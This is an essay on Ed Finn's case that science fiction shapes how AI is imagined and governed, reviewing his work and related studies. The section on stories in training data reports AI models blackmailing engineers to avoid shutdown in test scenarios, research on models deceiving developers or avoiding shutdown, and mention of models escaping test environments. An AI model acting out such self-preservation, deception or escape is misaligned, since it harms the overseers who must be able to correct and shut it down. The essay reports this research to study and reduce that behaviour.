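# Ed Finn's case for using science fiction to imagine and govern AI

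## Who Ed Finn is and how his argument developed

Ed Finn is a literature scholar at Arizona State University who studies how stories about technology affect what people build and the rules they write for it. He makes three claims in his case for using science fiction in the governance of artificial intelligence. The first is that the stories a society shares about AI limit which systems and policies its members can imagine. The second is that imagination is a skill that improves with practice, and that the public should build it together. The third is that fiction writers and technical experts should produce stories together, and that policymakers should use those stories in their work. A reader can accept some of these claims without the others, for example by agreeing that *The Terminator* has distorted the public debate about AI while doubting that regulators need help from fiction writers.

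Finn sets out his argument most fully in the Winter 2025 essay *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*. There he defines "science fiction" loosely, as "useful stories about possible futures", and treats "speculative fiction" as the same thing.

Finn came to the subject from literature. Arizona State University's curriculum vitae *Ed Finn* lists a Princeton degree in comparative literature with a certificate in applications of computing, and a 2011 Stanford doctorate in English. Before graduate school he worked as a journalist at Time, Slate and Popular Science, according to the Center for Science and the Imagination's page *Ed Finn*. He founded that centre (CSI) at Arizona State in 2012 and still directs it. Since 2015 he has also been academic director of Future Tense, a partnership that runs events and publishes writing on emerging technology and society.

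The Center for Science and the Imagination (CSI) brings writers and artists together with scientists and policy people, and publishes the resulting fiction and essays. It says the most significant challenge facing humanity is that "too few people feel empowered to imagine their own futures". Its funders have included NASA, the National Science Foundation, Intel and Google. Google and the Hewlett Foundation also funded CSI's first large project on AI in science fiction, with a $150,000 grant for 2018 and 2019. Google, which has a large stake in AI, has therefore paid for some of the work behind Finn's argument, although his recent writing is critical of the AI industry.

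### Project Hieroglyph

Finn came to AI from a broader argument about science fiction and technological ambition. In 2011 the novelist Neal Stephenson told a conference in Washington that the United States had lost the practical ambition behind the moon landing and the interstate highways. Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State and a fellow panellist, replied: "Maybe this is your fault!" Finn told Marshall Terrill in *Interview with Hieroglyph Editor Ed Finn* (2014) that Crow blamed writers and film-makers for filling the culture with gloomy futures and giving engineers nothing they would want to build. In Smithsonian Magazine's version, *Dear Science Fiction Writers Stop Being So Pessimistic*, Crow told the writers they were the ones who had been "slacking off". The exchange led to the founding of CSI and to Project Hieroglyph, which put science fiction authors to work with researchers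 on ambitious, technically plausible futures. Stephenson uses "hieroglyph" to mean an invention in fiction so clear that everyone in a field recognises it and can work towards it, with Asimov's robot as the usual example.

Finn and Kathryn Cramer edited the project's anthology, *Hieroglyph: Stories and Visions for a Better Future*, which came out in September 2014. Stephenson's story was about a steel tower twenty kilometres tall, which he designed with Keith Hjelmstad, a professor of structural engineering. Finn told Terrill he had worried that in such pairings the writers might use the researchers as fact-checkers, or the researchers might use the writers to illustrate ideas they had already finished. He wanted each side to change what the other was doing, and that is still what he means by collaboration.

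Finn made his case publicly the same month in a Slate essay, *The Inspiration Drought* (2014). He asked why "all our narratives about the future" were fifty years old, and compared the endless retooling of *Star Trek* to the 1957 Chevrolets still running in Havana. Part of his explanation was that near-future stories are hard to write. A story set ten or twenty years ahead has to speculate as boldly as any other science fiction, but with very little time for the world to change, so writers fall back on phasers and swishing doors. Finn mentioned AI only in passing, writing that Asimov's robot stories had so shaped the idea of the robot that roboticists were still grappling with his Three Laws.

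Finn gave Terrill three examples as evidence that stories influence engineers: Google's wish to build the *Star Trek* computer, Jules Verne's placing of a moon launch near Cape Canaveral, and the effect of an H. G. Wells novel about atomic war on the physicist Leo Szilard. Verne's launch site is a good guess rather than an influence. The Szilard and Google cases do look like influence, but they were chosen because the invention came or because somebody is still trying to build it, and they don't show what the same people would have done without the story.

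Critics soon objected, mostly to Stephenson. Within weeks of the anthology's publication, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam replied in *Don’t Diss Dystopias* (2014) that warning tales are as important as optimistic ones. Finn's position was never as optimistic as the one Naam was attacking. Asked on public radio about his centre's "thoughtfully optimistic" approach, he proposed to "use the nightmares and the dreams together", as ASU News reported in *Imagining possible worlds with sci-fi*. About a decade after Stephenson's first call, a critic in Blood Knife was harsher, pointing out that Project Hieroglyph was no longer active and asking where the promised techno-optimist renaissance was.

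That criticism applies to the 2014 version of the argument, in which new visions were supposed to "drive research, discovery and innovation". But Finn was already using a softer measure of success. When Terrill asked how the anthology had worked out, Finn pointed to the participants, who had changed their plans after talking to one another, and called that the proof of concept. Eleven years later he said more directly that the most important outputs of CSI's projects are the people who come to see their work differently. Such a change is easier to achieve than a twenty-kilometre tower, but harder for an outsider to check.

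### Future Tense Fiction

In April 2016 Future Tense, then a partnership of Arizona State, Slate and the think tank New America, began publishing a series of commissioned near-future stories called Future Tense Fiction. Each story comes with original artwork and an expert's essay responding to it. The first story was "Mika Model" by Paolo Bacigalupi, and the robotics lawyer Ryan Calo responded with "When a Robot Kills, Is It Murder or Product Liability?"

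In an interview that summer for ASU Now's *A storied future* (2016), Finn said that Torie Bosch, Slate's Future Tense editor, had come up with the idea of a response essay, and that he had suggested Calo more or less spontaneously. He was delighted with the result because Calo had said the story made things he half knew from his own field sharper and more useful. Finn also thought a story adds something to a laboratory result, because an engineer can show that a device works, but a storyteller has to decide "what room in the house you're going to put this in", where the buttons go and how everyone feels about it.

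Finn relied on Calo's reaction again in the 2025 essay, quoting his remark that the story had revealed a connection in robotics law that "had never before occurred to me". It is a good example because Calo is an expert in the field the story touched and said specifically what he had gained. But it is one scholar's testimony about one story from the series' first instalment, and nine years of further stories had appeared by the time Finn used it again.

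The series ran about once a quarter at first and went monthly in 2018, according to ASU News' *ASU-Slate publication catches attention of Hollywood movie makers* (2023), which covered Ben Stiller's plan to film one of the stories, David Iserson's "This, But Again". A 2019 anthology collected fourteen of the stories under themes that included work, sport, memory and artificial intelligence, as ASU Now described in *Visions of many futures* (2019). In 2024 the series moved from Slate to Issues in Science and Technology, a policy journal of the National Academy of Sciences and Arizona State, and it now has an email newsletter. The move changed the likely audience. Finn had said in 2016 that he hoped to reach people who never read science fiction, and Slate was a sensible place to look for them. Readers of Issues are closer to the policy experts whom the third claim is about.

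The format has barely changed. On 30 October, Issues published *Critical Functions* (2026), a story by Troy L. Wiggins about two cousins who collect and trade abandoned military equipment in a swampy, postwar future. Lena Trabucco wrote the response, "The Danger of Intelligence Without Trust".

### *What Algorithms Want*

Computation became central to Finn's thinking with his 2017 book, *What Algorithms Want: Imagination in the Age of Computing*. In the textbook sense, an algorithm is a list of steps that a machine can carry out to solve a problem. Finn argues that the algorithms people live with are much more than that. A search engine or a ride-hailing app applies a tidy abstract model to an untidy world, which it never quite fits. Programmers, companies and users fill the gap, largely with assumptions. Most users do not notice it and treat code much as people have long treated spells and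 vows, as words that bring about what they describe, so they trust the output. Finn traces this through Siri, Netflix, Bitcoin and Uber's cartoon map of cars. Imagination influences both engineers, who build towards a machine they have met in fiction, such as the *Star Trek* computer, and users, who picture an authority behind the interface that may not be there. As a remedy, Finn proposes a habit he calls algorithmic reading, which means examining a computational system as a critic examines a text, with attention to who made it, how it works and what it leaves out.

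Nine years later, Finn restated the theme more bluntly in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He described a slide "from a rational to a religious relationship with computation", in which people defer to black boxes and, at worst, treat them as infallible gods. He cited an experiment with simulated drone strikes in which participants tended to change their decisions when an AI system disagreed with them. The experiment is evidence of deference, which is all Finn's case needs. It is open to interpretation whether that deference is religious or just the ordinary trust people place in any instrument they think has better information than they do.

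The book gave people outside literature departments a reason to care about stories about machines. If people fill gaps in their understanding of a system with imagined material, it matters what material is available to them. Finn took this argument to the New York Times, which ran "A Smarter Way to Think About Intelligent Machines" on 15 November 2018. The Google and Hewlett money went into a survey of how science fiction depicts AI, which he published with Andrew Dana Hudson and Ruth Wylie in 2021.

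By then the pandemic had made a second question more pressing for Finn: "How do we get better at imagining together?" He asked it in *Imagining Futures Together* (2021), an essay for the Science Fiction Research Association's review that grew out of Us in Flux, CSI's series of stories and conversations. He tied the answer to resilience, a society's ability to get through upheaval. In 2014 he had mostly asked for better stories, but now he wanted the public to become more practised at making them. Papers on "collaborative imagination" and "applied imagination" followed in 2021 and 2023.

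### The 2025 essay and after

Finn brings these strands together in his Winter 2025 essay. He admits that he had long used science fiction in the conventional way, as shorthand (*The Terminator* for AI, *Gattaca* for genetic engineering) to get people talking before the real discussion began. Running CSI changed his mind, and he now sees writers and scientists as doing related work, since both explore the "adjacent possible", the worlds people might reach from the present state of science and society.

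Finn says fiction contributes a quality he calls speculative specificity. An invention can stay vague while it is only a concept, but once a character has to live with it, the writer must decide who owns it, who pays for it and maintains it, whether it needs plugging in, and what happens "if you drop a piece of toast into it". This develops the 2016 remark about rooms and buttons into a method. Finn wants research-based, technically plausible and hopeful stories, which he calls "policy futures", brought into debates about science and technology policy.

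In the essay, Finn also limits what he claims for science fiction. He writes that its role is "not predictive, but exploratory", and that for every success like Verne's submarine there are "a zillion misses". In 2014 he had been more willing to count Verne's successes in the genre's favour. He had also earlier regretted the loss of "a collective narrative that everyone can buy into", but his 2025 rules for speculators recommend two or three futures over one. Having several futures suits exploration because a group finds out what it would prefer by comparing them.

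His main illustration is *Star Trek*. The series is famous for a communicator that prefigured the mobile phone, but its writers mostly missed what universal communication would bring, such as spam, disinformation and social media. Finn does not mind, because he thinks the show was meant to change how audiences felt about the future. It offered them a protopia, an imperfect world that keeps getting better.

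This fits poorly with the best-known line in the essay, that good science fiction imagines "not just the automobile, but also the traffic jam". (Finn credits the thought to Isaac Asimov and Frederik Pohl, though *How Can Science Fiction Help Design Better Science and Tech Policies?*, an announcement in Issues in Science and Technology of an event based on the essay, quotes the line as his.) *Star Trek* fails by that standard, and Finn himself says that it missed the traffic jams. In effect, he credits fiction with two separate uses, foreseeing side effects and giving people a future worth wanting, and *Star Trek*, his favourite example, serves only the second.

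The limit is also looser than it first appears. No single story has to come true, but Finn describes fiction in the same essay as "an early warning system for the near future" and expects its regular use to help policymakers spot unintended consequences. A warning system has to be right some of the time, so the test for policy purposes would be whether a group that works with stories identifies more of the consequences that later matter than the same group would in an ordinary meeting. The essay contains anecdotes about this but no such comparison.

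Since then Finn has mostly been carrying the argument to new audiences. In *How Science Fiction Can Inspire Real-World Innovation with Ed Finn* (2025), an episode of the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope Podcast, he described a collective imagination stuck in dystopian loops or unable to get beyond the status quo. The second problem is more interesting because cheerful fiction does not obviously solve it. A pleasant story can leave every existing institution unchanged. The episode also discussed how hard it is to write a gripping story about social change, which people who call for "better dreams" tend to overlook. He and Wylie, identified in the show notes as co-directors of CSI, later talked to Lisa Kay Solomon about putting imagination into practice. Their examples in Solomon's *How Sci-Fi Fuels Positive Futures* included children who build drawing robots and then argue about who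 deserves credit for the art.

On 23 October 2026 Finn began a semi-regular column in the Future Tense Fiction newsletter. In the first instalment he returned to the religious deference discussed in his 2017 book and argued that stories about AI now shape the machines themselves as well as the people who build and regulate them.

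## How stories limit what people think AI can be

Finn's first claim is that science fiction and innovation form a "feedback loop", as he put it in Issues in Science and Technology in 2025. Films and novels give people pictures of what an intelligent machine would be like. Engineers, executives and officials reason with those pictures, often without noticing, and some of the assumptions end up in products and rules. New fiction then responds to the world that results. Finn thinks that if the shared stock of images (the "social imaginary") is poor, a society will struggle even to talk about the systems it is getting, "much less regulate" them.

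Some links in a loop like this can be real while others are not. *The Terminator* plausibly affects how a student pictures a robot, but it is much harder to tell whether it affects what a legislature passes, and few researchers have looked. The best evidence concerns a link that Finn stressed only in 2026, between stories and how the machines themselves behave.

### The old nightmares

On 15 November 2018, Finn's centre and New America's Open Technology Institute launched AI Policy Futures, a year-long project on AI in fiction. The New York Times ran Finn's essay on intelligent machines the same day, and the Center for Science and the Imagination's *AI Policy Futures* page lists it under the blunter title "Don't Be Scared of Killer Robots". In a statement in New America's *Arizona State University and OTI Launch "AI Policy Futures"* (2018), Finn said that people who are always "looking over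 our shoulders for killer robots" are not looking ahead for the outcomes they might want.

By 2025, Finn was complaining about two nightmares of AI, the autonomous killer robot (*The Terminator*, *Ex Machina*) and the godlike supermachine (*The Matrix*, *Her*). While people picture those, he wrote, AI is already sifting job candidates, evaluating loan applications and making decisions in health care. Hardly anyone pictures a loan-scoring model, because it would make a poor film villain.

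Finn also criticises the everyday vocabulary for AI. "Digital assistant" suggests a helpful person, and companies encourage the idea with names like Siri and Claude, which leads users into what he calls "a dangerous category error". He dislikes the worriers' phrase "existential threats" as apocalyptic and the sceptics' "glorified autocomplete" as a dismissive anachronism. He suggests thinking of a large language model as a big, complex system that a user can only partly perceive, like a forest or a flock of starlings.

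Finn's starling metaphor helps explain perception, but it obscures responsibility. A company trains a language model, sells it and can change it overnight, while nobody designed the starlings or charges for access to them. Finn's own method involves asking who owns and maintains an invention, and his metaphor makes those questions harder to ask.

### AI in recent science fiction

Finn also wanted to know whether newer fiction offered anything better. In 2021, he, Hudson and Wylie published a survey in the journal AI & Society, *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?* To find the themes that mattered for AI's near future, they interviewed technologists, science fiction writers and other experts, and held a workshop. They also led an analysis of almost 100 recent stories about AI and drew up a preliminary taxonomy. Its categories included how much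 each fictional AI could decide for itself, how far its operations extended, and who owned or controlled it.

The stories were ambiguous on all of these points. Finn later summed this up as "Nobody knows what AI is", even in fiction, where the author can decide everything. He added that it was no surprise people understood real AI so poorly.

Public ideas about AI could easily be shaping the stories, since writers may be vague about AI because engineers and the public are. The survey describes stories and did not measure their effect on readers. An author may also have good reasons to hide who controls a machine, most obviously to create suspense.

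The result is harder to reconcile with Finn's idea of speculative specificity, because ownership is one of the details a story is supposed to specify. Writers evidently don't include it unless somebody asks them to. The project later commissioned its own stories.

Other scholars share this view. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics who work on AI and its future. The academics thought the dominant stories present AI as either a threat or a miracle cure, and that both kinds mislead the public. They wanted more stories about ordinary life with the technology. The interviews are evidence of what scholars believe about the public, but learning what the public itself thinks would require asking people who don't study AI.

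### How stories affect the public

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 Budapest undergraduates who were not studying science or technology, half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, whether or not either seemed likely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students really expected.

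The students easily described bad futures, often taking them from existing stories. One answered only, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it, and one student who had never seen *The Terminator* said it had influenced him anyway. Their good futures were less developed, with better health care, more security, or a robot to do the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "AI futures imagination gap".

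Only two of the students thought science fiction was highly realistic. Most thought it greatly exaggerated a grain of truth, and they placed the worst scenarios a century or two away. The stories seem to have limited what these students could imagine more than what they believed, and Finn's case depends on that effect on imagination.

The interviews can't establish that films caused the gap, because they included no comparison group that had grown up without Hollywood. Disaster is also easier to tell as a story than contentment, as some of the students pointed out. The later interviews suggest that using AI can draw people's attention to its near-term problems without the help of better fiction. Students who had used ChatGPT talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions, which are the problems Finn wants people to notice, though many of them still found the future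 hard to imagine.

Finn helped test directly whether beliefs about AI change people's experience of it. For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), he worked with Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and Pattie Maes of MIT. They had 310 people talk to a chatbot about mental health. Each participant first read that the AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Half of each group then talked to GPT-3, a language model of the time, and half to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

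According to MIT News, 88% of the people who read that the AI was caring believed it, as did 79% of those who read that it had no motives, but only 44% of those who read that it was manipulative. People who thought the AI cared about them also found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job, and these effects were stronger with GPT-3. They also wrote to it more warmly, and it replied in kind, which partly confirmed their belief.

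That is a real feedback loop on a very small scale. But reading a statement about this particular chatbot a minute before using it is very different from having seen a film ten years ago. The trust ratings also compare people by what they ended up believing, and a trusting person may be more likely both to believe that a machine is caring and to rate it highly. People also resisted the manipulative description most, which would be surprising if dark images of AI influenced the public so strongly.

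### Builders and officials

Finn's evidence about the people who build AI is mostly anecdotal. In his October 2026 column, he mentions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, referred to the film *Her* when introducing a new version of ChatGPT, and that AI researchers joke nervously about creating Skynet, the machine enemy in *The Terminator*. He accuses the industry's leaders of mistaking dystopias for goals. Altman's reference is weak evidence that the film shaped the product, because *Her* was also convenient shorthand for a talking chatbot.

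The historian Jill Lepore likewise holds that technology leaders misread science fiction, and Finn builds much of the column around her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. She uses "artificial state" to mean the digital infrastructure that governments and companies use to automate public discourse and eventually control it. She traces it back to the punch card and the demographic profile. By her account, much of the present situation came from commerce and record-keeping, and it would probably have come about even if technology leaders had read different novels.

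Misreading is also a problem for Finn's remedy. If an executive can watch a cautionary film and come away with a product plan, a story's content does not determine how its audience responds. Someone could also misread one of Finn's hopeful stories as an advertisement.

Finn argues in the column that AI's apparent inevitability rests on human choices. He says the industry's advocates call the technology incredibly dangerous but insist on building it as fast as possible, and call it ungovernable while offering to regulate it themselves. He concludes that the artificial state is "incredibly brittle" because it depends on many people continuing to imagine it. He is right that these are choices, but "brittle" goes too far, because a data centre keeps running even if nobody finds the story behind it convincing.

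There is even less evidence that stories shape how officials think about AI. Timnit Gebru, a leading AI researcher quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, says pop culture has "huge power to shape peoples' thinking". But in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter noted that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely test it empirically, so she interviewed people about the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. Finn's 2025 essay includes no similar research and does not trace any AI rule back to a story.

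Some critics agree with Finn that stories narrow the options but draw the opposite lesson. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives about AI risk carry hidden assumptions and can crowd out other approaches to governance. It recommends avoiding "speculative dogmatism" and regulating pragmatically, whereas Finn wants more speculation of a better kind. He can fairly say that a story about a hiring system five years from now is hardly dogmatic, especially when readers can compare it with two other stories. But he also complains that people have lost sight of the near future, and a critic could reply that the quickest way to see it is to study the hiring systems already in use.

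### Stories in training data

In the 2026 column, Finn argues that stories about what AI might be "shape what AI *actually becomes*" because language models learn from those stories too. A model learns by predicting text from an enormous collection, which includes a great deal of fiction and argument about AI. When a user addresses it as an AI assistant, it draws on that material to predict what such a character would do.

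Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached a similar view while investigating why its models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in tests with invented scenarios. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to gaps in the safety training, which had dealt almost entirely with ordinary chat. They argue that in unfamiliar situations, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI learned from its original training text. They think those expectations "most likely" came from science fiction.

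They tried to correct this with more fiction, using a language model to write stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was aimed at the blackmail test, but further training on them significantly reduced the bad behaviour. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account, reports that a larger set of documents, which combined such stories with material on the principles Anthropic has written for Claude, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

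Finn slightly misdescribes this work when he writes that Anthropic trained models on speculative stories about AI assistants giving sound advice in ethically ambiguous situations. The stories and the advice came from separate datasets, and the advice dataset consisted of chats in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant helps. The difference matters because a small set of these chats did as much good as a set of scenarios that was 28 times larger and modelled on the test itself. Both stories and chats can include an AI's ethical reasoning, which also made a large difference. Examples of an AI simply declining to misbehave reduced the failure rate from 22% to 15%, while examples that included its ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%.

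Another of the team's results complicates Finn's objection to giving AI human names. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The Claude character seems to help the model behave better, even though treating Claude as a person may well mislead users.

Anthropic did not train a version of Claude without science fiction, so its explanation remains an inference. Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closer to a proper test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained small language models from scratch and varied only the material about AI. The models then faced thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one acceptable and one misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers wrote the added documents about AI to match one set of scenarios and held back a second set to see whether any effect would extend to it.

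| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI does seem to make models behave somewhat worse, and adding good examples helps far more than removing bad ones. After identical further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The extra dark material did surprisingly little harm. After the further training, the model that had received it throughout did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to correct. But dark documents added only late in training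 caused a lasting increase in bad choices.

This finding supports Finn's preference for writing new stories over lamenting old ones. It is weaker evidence about fiction in particular, because Tice and colleagues removed and added research papers and news articles along with stories. Some of the text that makes models worse may be safety researchers' warnings. Many of the helpful documents show an AI that considers the wrong action and then decides against it, so they were not especially cheerful either.

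Language models, rather than novelists, wrote the nearly 15 million documents for the experiment, more than any workshop of writers and engineers could produce. A good story might still serve as a pattern for the machine-written ones, but nobody has tested this. The experiment tested small models on simple choices, and Anthropic says it still can't rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

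### Whether killer robots were a distraction

The blackmail results make it harder to separate old fictional fears about AI from real systems. If a model threatens an engineer because its training text is full of AIs that do such things, then fiction has caused a fault in real software. The Next Web (2026) remarked that "the cost is the same" even if the AI was only playing a part.

In 2025 Finn treated loss of control mainly as a distraction from the urgent debate about governing AI, but he now treats it as part of that debate. He wrote in 2025 that killer robots and supermachines were "perhaps" on the horizon, and listed talk of existential threats among the things that mislead people. His 2026 column opens with advanced models escaping their test environments, and he calls it an "existential" question whether AI companies are pursuing research that "could sideline humanity entirely". Most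 of the column is still about corporate power and money, and he does not present any of this as a change of mind.

People who take catastrophic risk seriously can use Finn's own theory to challenge him on this. He calls science fiction an early warning system, and decades of films about machines escaping human control seem to show that system working. His best reply would be that the films got the details wrong. Stories about vengeful robot armies are little help in thinking about software that gains access to systems it shouldn't, built by companies racing to list on the stock market.

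Opponents of regulation also use this diagnosis, arguing that films about murderous computers have frightened the public into supporting pauses, moratoria and a licensing agency for advanced AI. This is awkward for Finn, who wants more public control of AI. But the argument is weak, because whether people first heard of a danger in a film has no bearing on whether it is real.

The films may even have made catastrophic risk harder to discuss. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it sounds like the plot of a film. In *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, Hilden reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, has had to contend with the Terminator since it first raised the subject. Like Finn, the institute now asks for hopeful stories and holds up *Star Trek* as a model.

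## Imagination as a capacity the public should build

Finn thinks almost anyone could help make better stories. His second claim is that imagination is an ordinary mental faculty that gets stronger with practice, and that schools, employers and governments can encourage or weaken it.

Finn gives imagination a larger role than most people would, one that includes ordinary perception. In *Imagining Futures Together* he borrowed an example from Etienne Pelaprat and Michael Cole. The human eye constantly moves across a scene, and if a device holds an image perfectly still against the retina, the image fades to grey. The brain therefore works from scattered samples, and Pelaprat and Cole argue that imagination joins them into a continuous world. Finn thinks the same faculty lets people picture worlds that don't exist yet, and what it would be like to live in them.

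In Finn's view, people who can't see past the status quo have plenty of imagination but use it to maintain the present. In *The Imagination Engine*, an interview for a Siemens community site, he told Johnston (2025) that people put so much energy into imagining the world as it is that they call anything else impossible, and that "we self-censor". He compared imagination to physical fitness, which fades without exercise.

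Finn calls building imaginative capacity "an essential collective project". Masters and Hernandez (2022), in *Imagining Better Futures for American Democracy*, quote him calling imagination "the ignition system" for humanity in the 21st century. He does not seem to use the phrase "civic infrastructure", though it would fit what he wants the public to build. Others do write of "imagination infrastructure", a term Ruth Potts and Keri Facer use in the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Interrogating imagination infrastructure* (2025) for the institutions and processes that sustain imagination, much as others sustain health and education. They warn that the term can stretch to cover everything.

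Finn is less clear about whether the capacity belongs to individuals or groups. In his 2025 essay he calls it "a cognitive capacity available to everyone", but he told Johnston that it is "a social capability" that emerges from groups. Schools could teach it if it belongs to individuals, but if it belongs to groups, people need places to meet and reasons to listen to one another. His co-director, Ruth Wylie, told Potts and Facer that kindergartens are full of imagination until standardised assessment gradually drives it out of the children. If she is right, building the capacity would partly mean ending some of what schools already do.

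### What the experts couldn't picture

Finn argues that even experts have limited imagination, and his main example is a study by the climate researcher Manjana Milkoreit. As he describes it in Issues in Science and Technology, people working in the UN climate negotiations had "a very limited capacity to imagine possible climate futures". They had few stories about what success would look like beyond lower numbers for warming or atmospheric carbon.

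The study seems to be Milkoreit's doctoral thesis, *Mindmade Politics* (2013). She interviewed participants in the negotiations, mapped how their beliefs and emotions connected, and used an online sorting exercise to find groups who thought alike. She did find "a serious undervaluation of the distant future" and a neglect of the science of climate tipping points. But in her summary, the most important obstacle to cooperation is a clash of belief systems, some of which include ideas of justice while others follow national interest.

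People can picture the future clearly and still undervalue it. A negotiator may vividly imagine the flooded coastline of 2100 but give it little weight because her government sent her to protect its interests this year, and a storytelling workshop would not change her instructions.

Finn asks how the rest of us can imagine a climate future if the best-informed people can't. The thesis doesn't present negotiators as worse at this than anyone else. In *Climate Change and the Imagination* (2015), an interview with IASS, a research institute in Potsdam, Milkoreit said that humans in general are weak at imagining what they have never seen, such as how life after 3°C of warming would differ from life after 1.5°C. But Finn also says that specialisation breeds tunnel vision, so the rest of us may find it easier.

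Milkoreit also has doubts about the remedy, although she was leading a project on imagination and climate at Finn's university when she gave the interview. She called imagination "a double-edged sword" because a vivid picture of one future can obscure the others. Two years later, in *Imaginary Politics*, Milkoreit (2017) agreed that societies need a collective capacity to envision and debate futures. But she wrote that the case for science fiction's role in transforming societies was "not yet supported by theory or empirical evidence", and set out to strengthen it.

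Finn's other example is a workshop he helped run for N Square, a funder and network that works on reducing nuclear risk. The nuclear policy experts who attended found it "almost impossible" to imagine a world without nuclear weapons, and several could see no plausible path to effective global governance of nuclear technology. Finn does not say how many experts took part. Those who saw no path may have been making a political judgement, since a person can picture a disarmed world in some detail and still think no government will give up its warheads.

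More encouragingly, N Square changed direction after several years of work with futurists and fiction writers. It reorganised itself around Horizon 2045, a project that aims to rethink human and planetary security. One result was Far Futures, for which writers, artists, musicians and policy experts imagined a world that had got rid of nuclear weapons. Finn doesn't say whether the sceptical experts changed their minds.

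Neither example involved people who work on AI. Climate negotiators have a temperature target and disarmament campaigners aim for zero weapons, but AI policy has no comparable number, so AI regulators may have an even hazier idea of success. However, AI policy also deals with changes that are only years away, so undervaluing the distant future is less of a problem. Horizon 2045 plans to extend Far Futures to AI, and Milkoreit's interviews would be worth repeating with AI officials before anyone assumes they have the same gap.

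### Measuring imagination

Finn has also studied imagination itself, in *Applied imagination* (Finn, Torrejon Capurro and colleagues, 2023). When the pandemic disrupted their plans for an academic conference on the subject, he and his colleagues instead recruited nine hosts to run online "salons" from April to June 2021, each with 4 to 12 participants. The groups discussed how to define imagination, how to foster it, and whether and how to measure it. Hosts chose their own guests and format. One convened members of four Indigenous nations, and another, the science fiction and fantasy author Troy L. Wiggins, gathered Black artists, educators and public servants in Memphis. The researchers looked for common themes in the recordings and the hosts' written reflections.

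Participants largely agreed that imagination matters to their work and that people can get better at it, and some called it a muscle. They said restrictive schools and workplaces, racism and exhaustion block it, and they recommended play, humour and time away from routine. Several groups also recommended constraints, like the fixed form of a haiku.

This is weak evidence that the capacity can be built. Finn and colleagues assumed from the start that people can strengthen imagination "like a muscle", and they asked the hosts to bring together "practitioners of imagination", many of whom earn their living from it. One host, Michael Bennett, is also an author of the paper. Such practitioners can describe very well what imagining is like and what hinders it, but they were unlikely to report that practice makes no difference.

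Some participants thought measuring imagination was impossible, and others found it morally suspect. In two salons, participants linked measurement to colonisation, because a dominant group would define imagination and money would then go to whatever fitted that definition. Many saw imagination as opposed to bureaucracy and institutions altogether, which Finn and colleagues call "a challenging finding for institutions, including our own".

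The objection is a good argument against giving schoolchildren an imagination score. But anyone who claims that imagination can be strengthened needs some way to tell whether it has been. People know that exercise builds muscle because they can lift more afterwards. Without a similar test, the claim is only a belief, and a city council choosing between imagination workshops and longer library hours has little evidence to guide it.

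Most of the salons were more open to indirect measures, such as how many different solutions a group explores or whether a text changes how its readers behave. Finn and colleagues suggest judging the methods rather than the people, which deals with much of the moral worry. A researcher could give some committees an imagination exercise and others an ordinary briefing, then ask outsiders to compare the options each committee produced. The outsiders would have to judge quality as well as number, since a committee can easily produce many bad ideas.

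They would also have to ask whom the ideas served. Participants in three salons stressed that imagination isn't naturally benign. One group discussed how it had supplied the rationale for prisons, and another how dominant groups impose their picture of the world on people they oppress. Finn and colleagues similarly observe that society has readily imagined predatory lending. More imaginative capacity could help people devise better frauds as well as laws. Finn usually pairs imagination with empathy, which would help, but only if the exercises build empathy too.

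### Ten minutes in the future

*Instant Futures* (Kloetzer and Kloetzer, 2025), a Swiss study, provides outside evidence on structured exercises. It draws on 176 very short stories by 88 undergraduates who took an elective course in environmental psychology between 2020 and 2023. Each student chose a place they knew well and spent ten minutes describing it thirty years ahead, in a future they would hate to live in. After the class shared these stories, the students spent another ten minutes describing the same place in a future they would like.

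Nearly 80% of the dark stories contained a recognisable element of science fiction, compared with only about 20% of the hopeful ones. In the dark stories, that element was most often a polluted, lifeless world like the one in *WALL-E*. More than half of the hopeful futures repeated the past, often a happy childhood memory, and one student wrote, "I hope this place stays the same." These results fit Finn's complaint that people have plenty of material for dystopias and little for anything better, and they match what Vicsek and Pinter heard from students in Budapest.

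Only four of the 88 hopeful stories followed what Kloetzer and Kloetzer call the *Star Trek* pattern, in which one powerful technology does immense good. In one, a glacier-making machine ends the water crisis in the Rhône valley. Finn might not want many more stories like this, because he thinks the biggest changes humanity needs are social and ethical.

Kloetzer and Kloetzer worried most about stories in which the catastrophe is over and all is well, with no convincing account of how anyone fixed it. These rose from 5% of the hopeful futures in 2020 to 38% in 2023, which they call a surrender of the imagination. The classes were small, with 18 to 32 stories of each type a year. The ten-line limit also left little room to explain the recovery, but it was the same in 2020, so it probably doesn't account for the rise.

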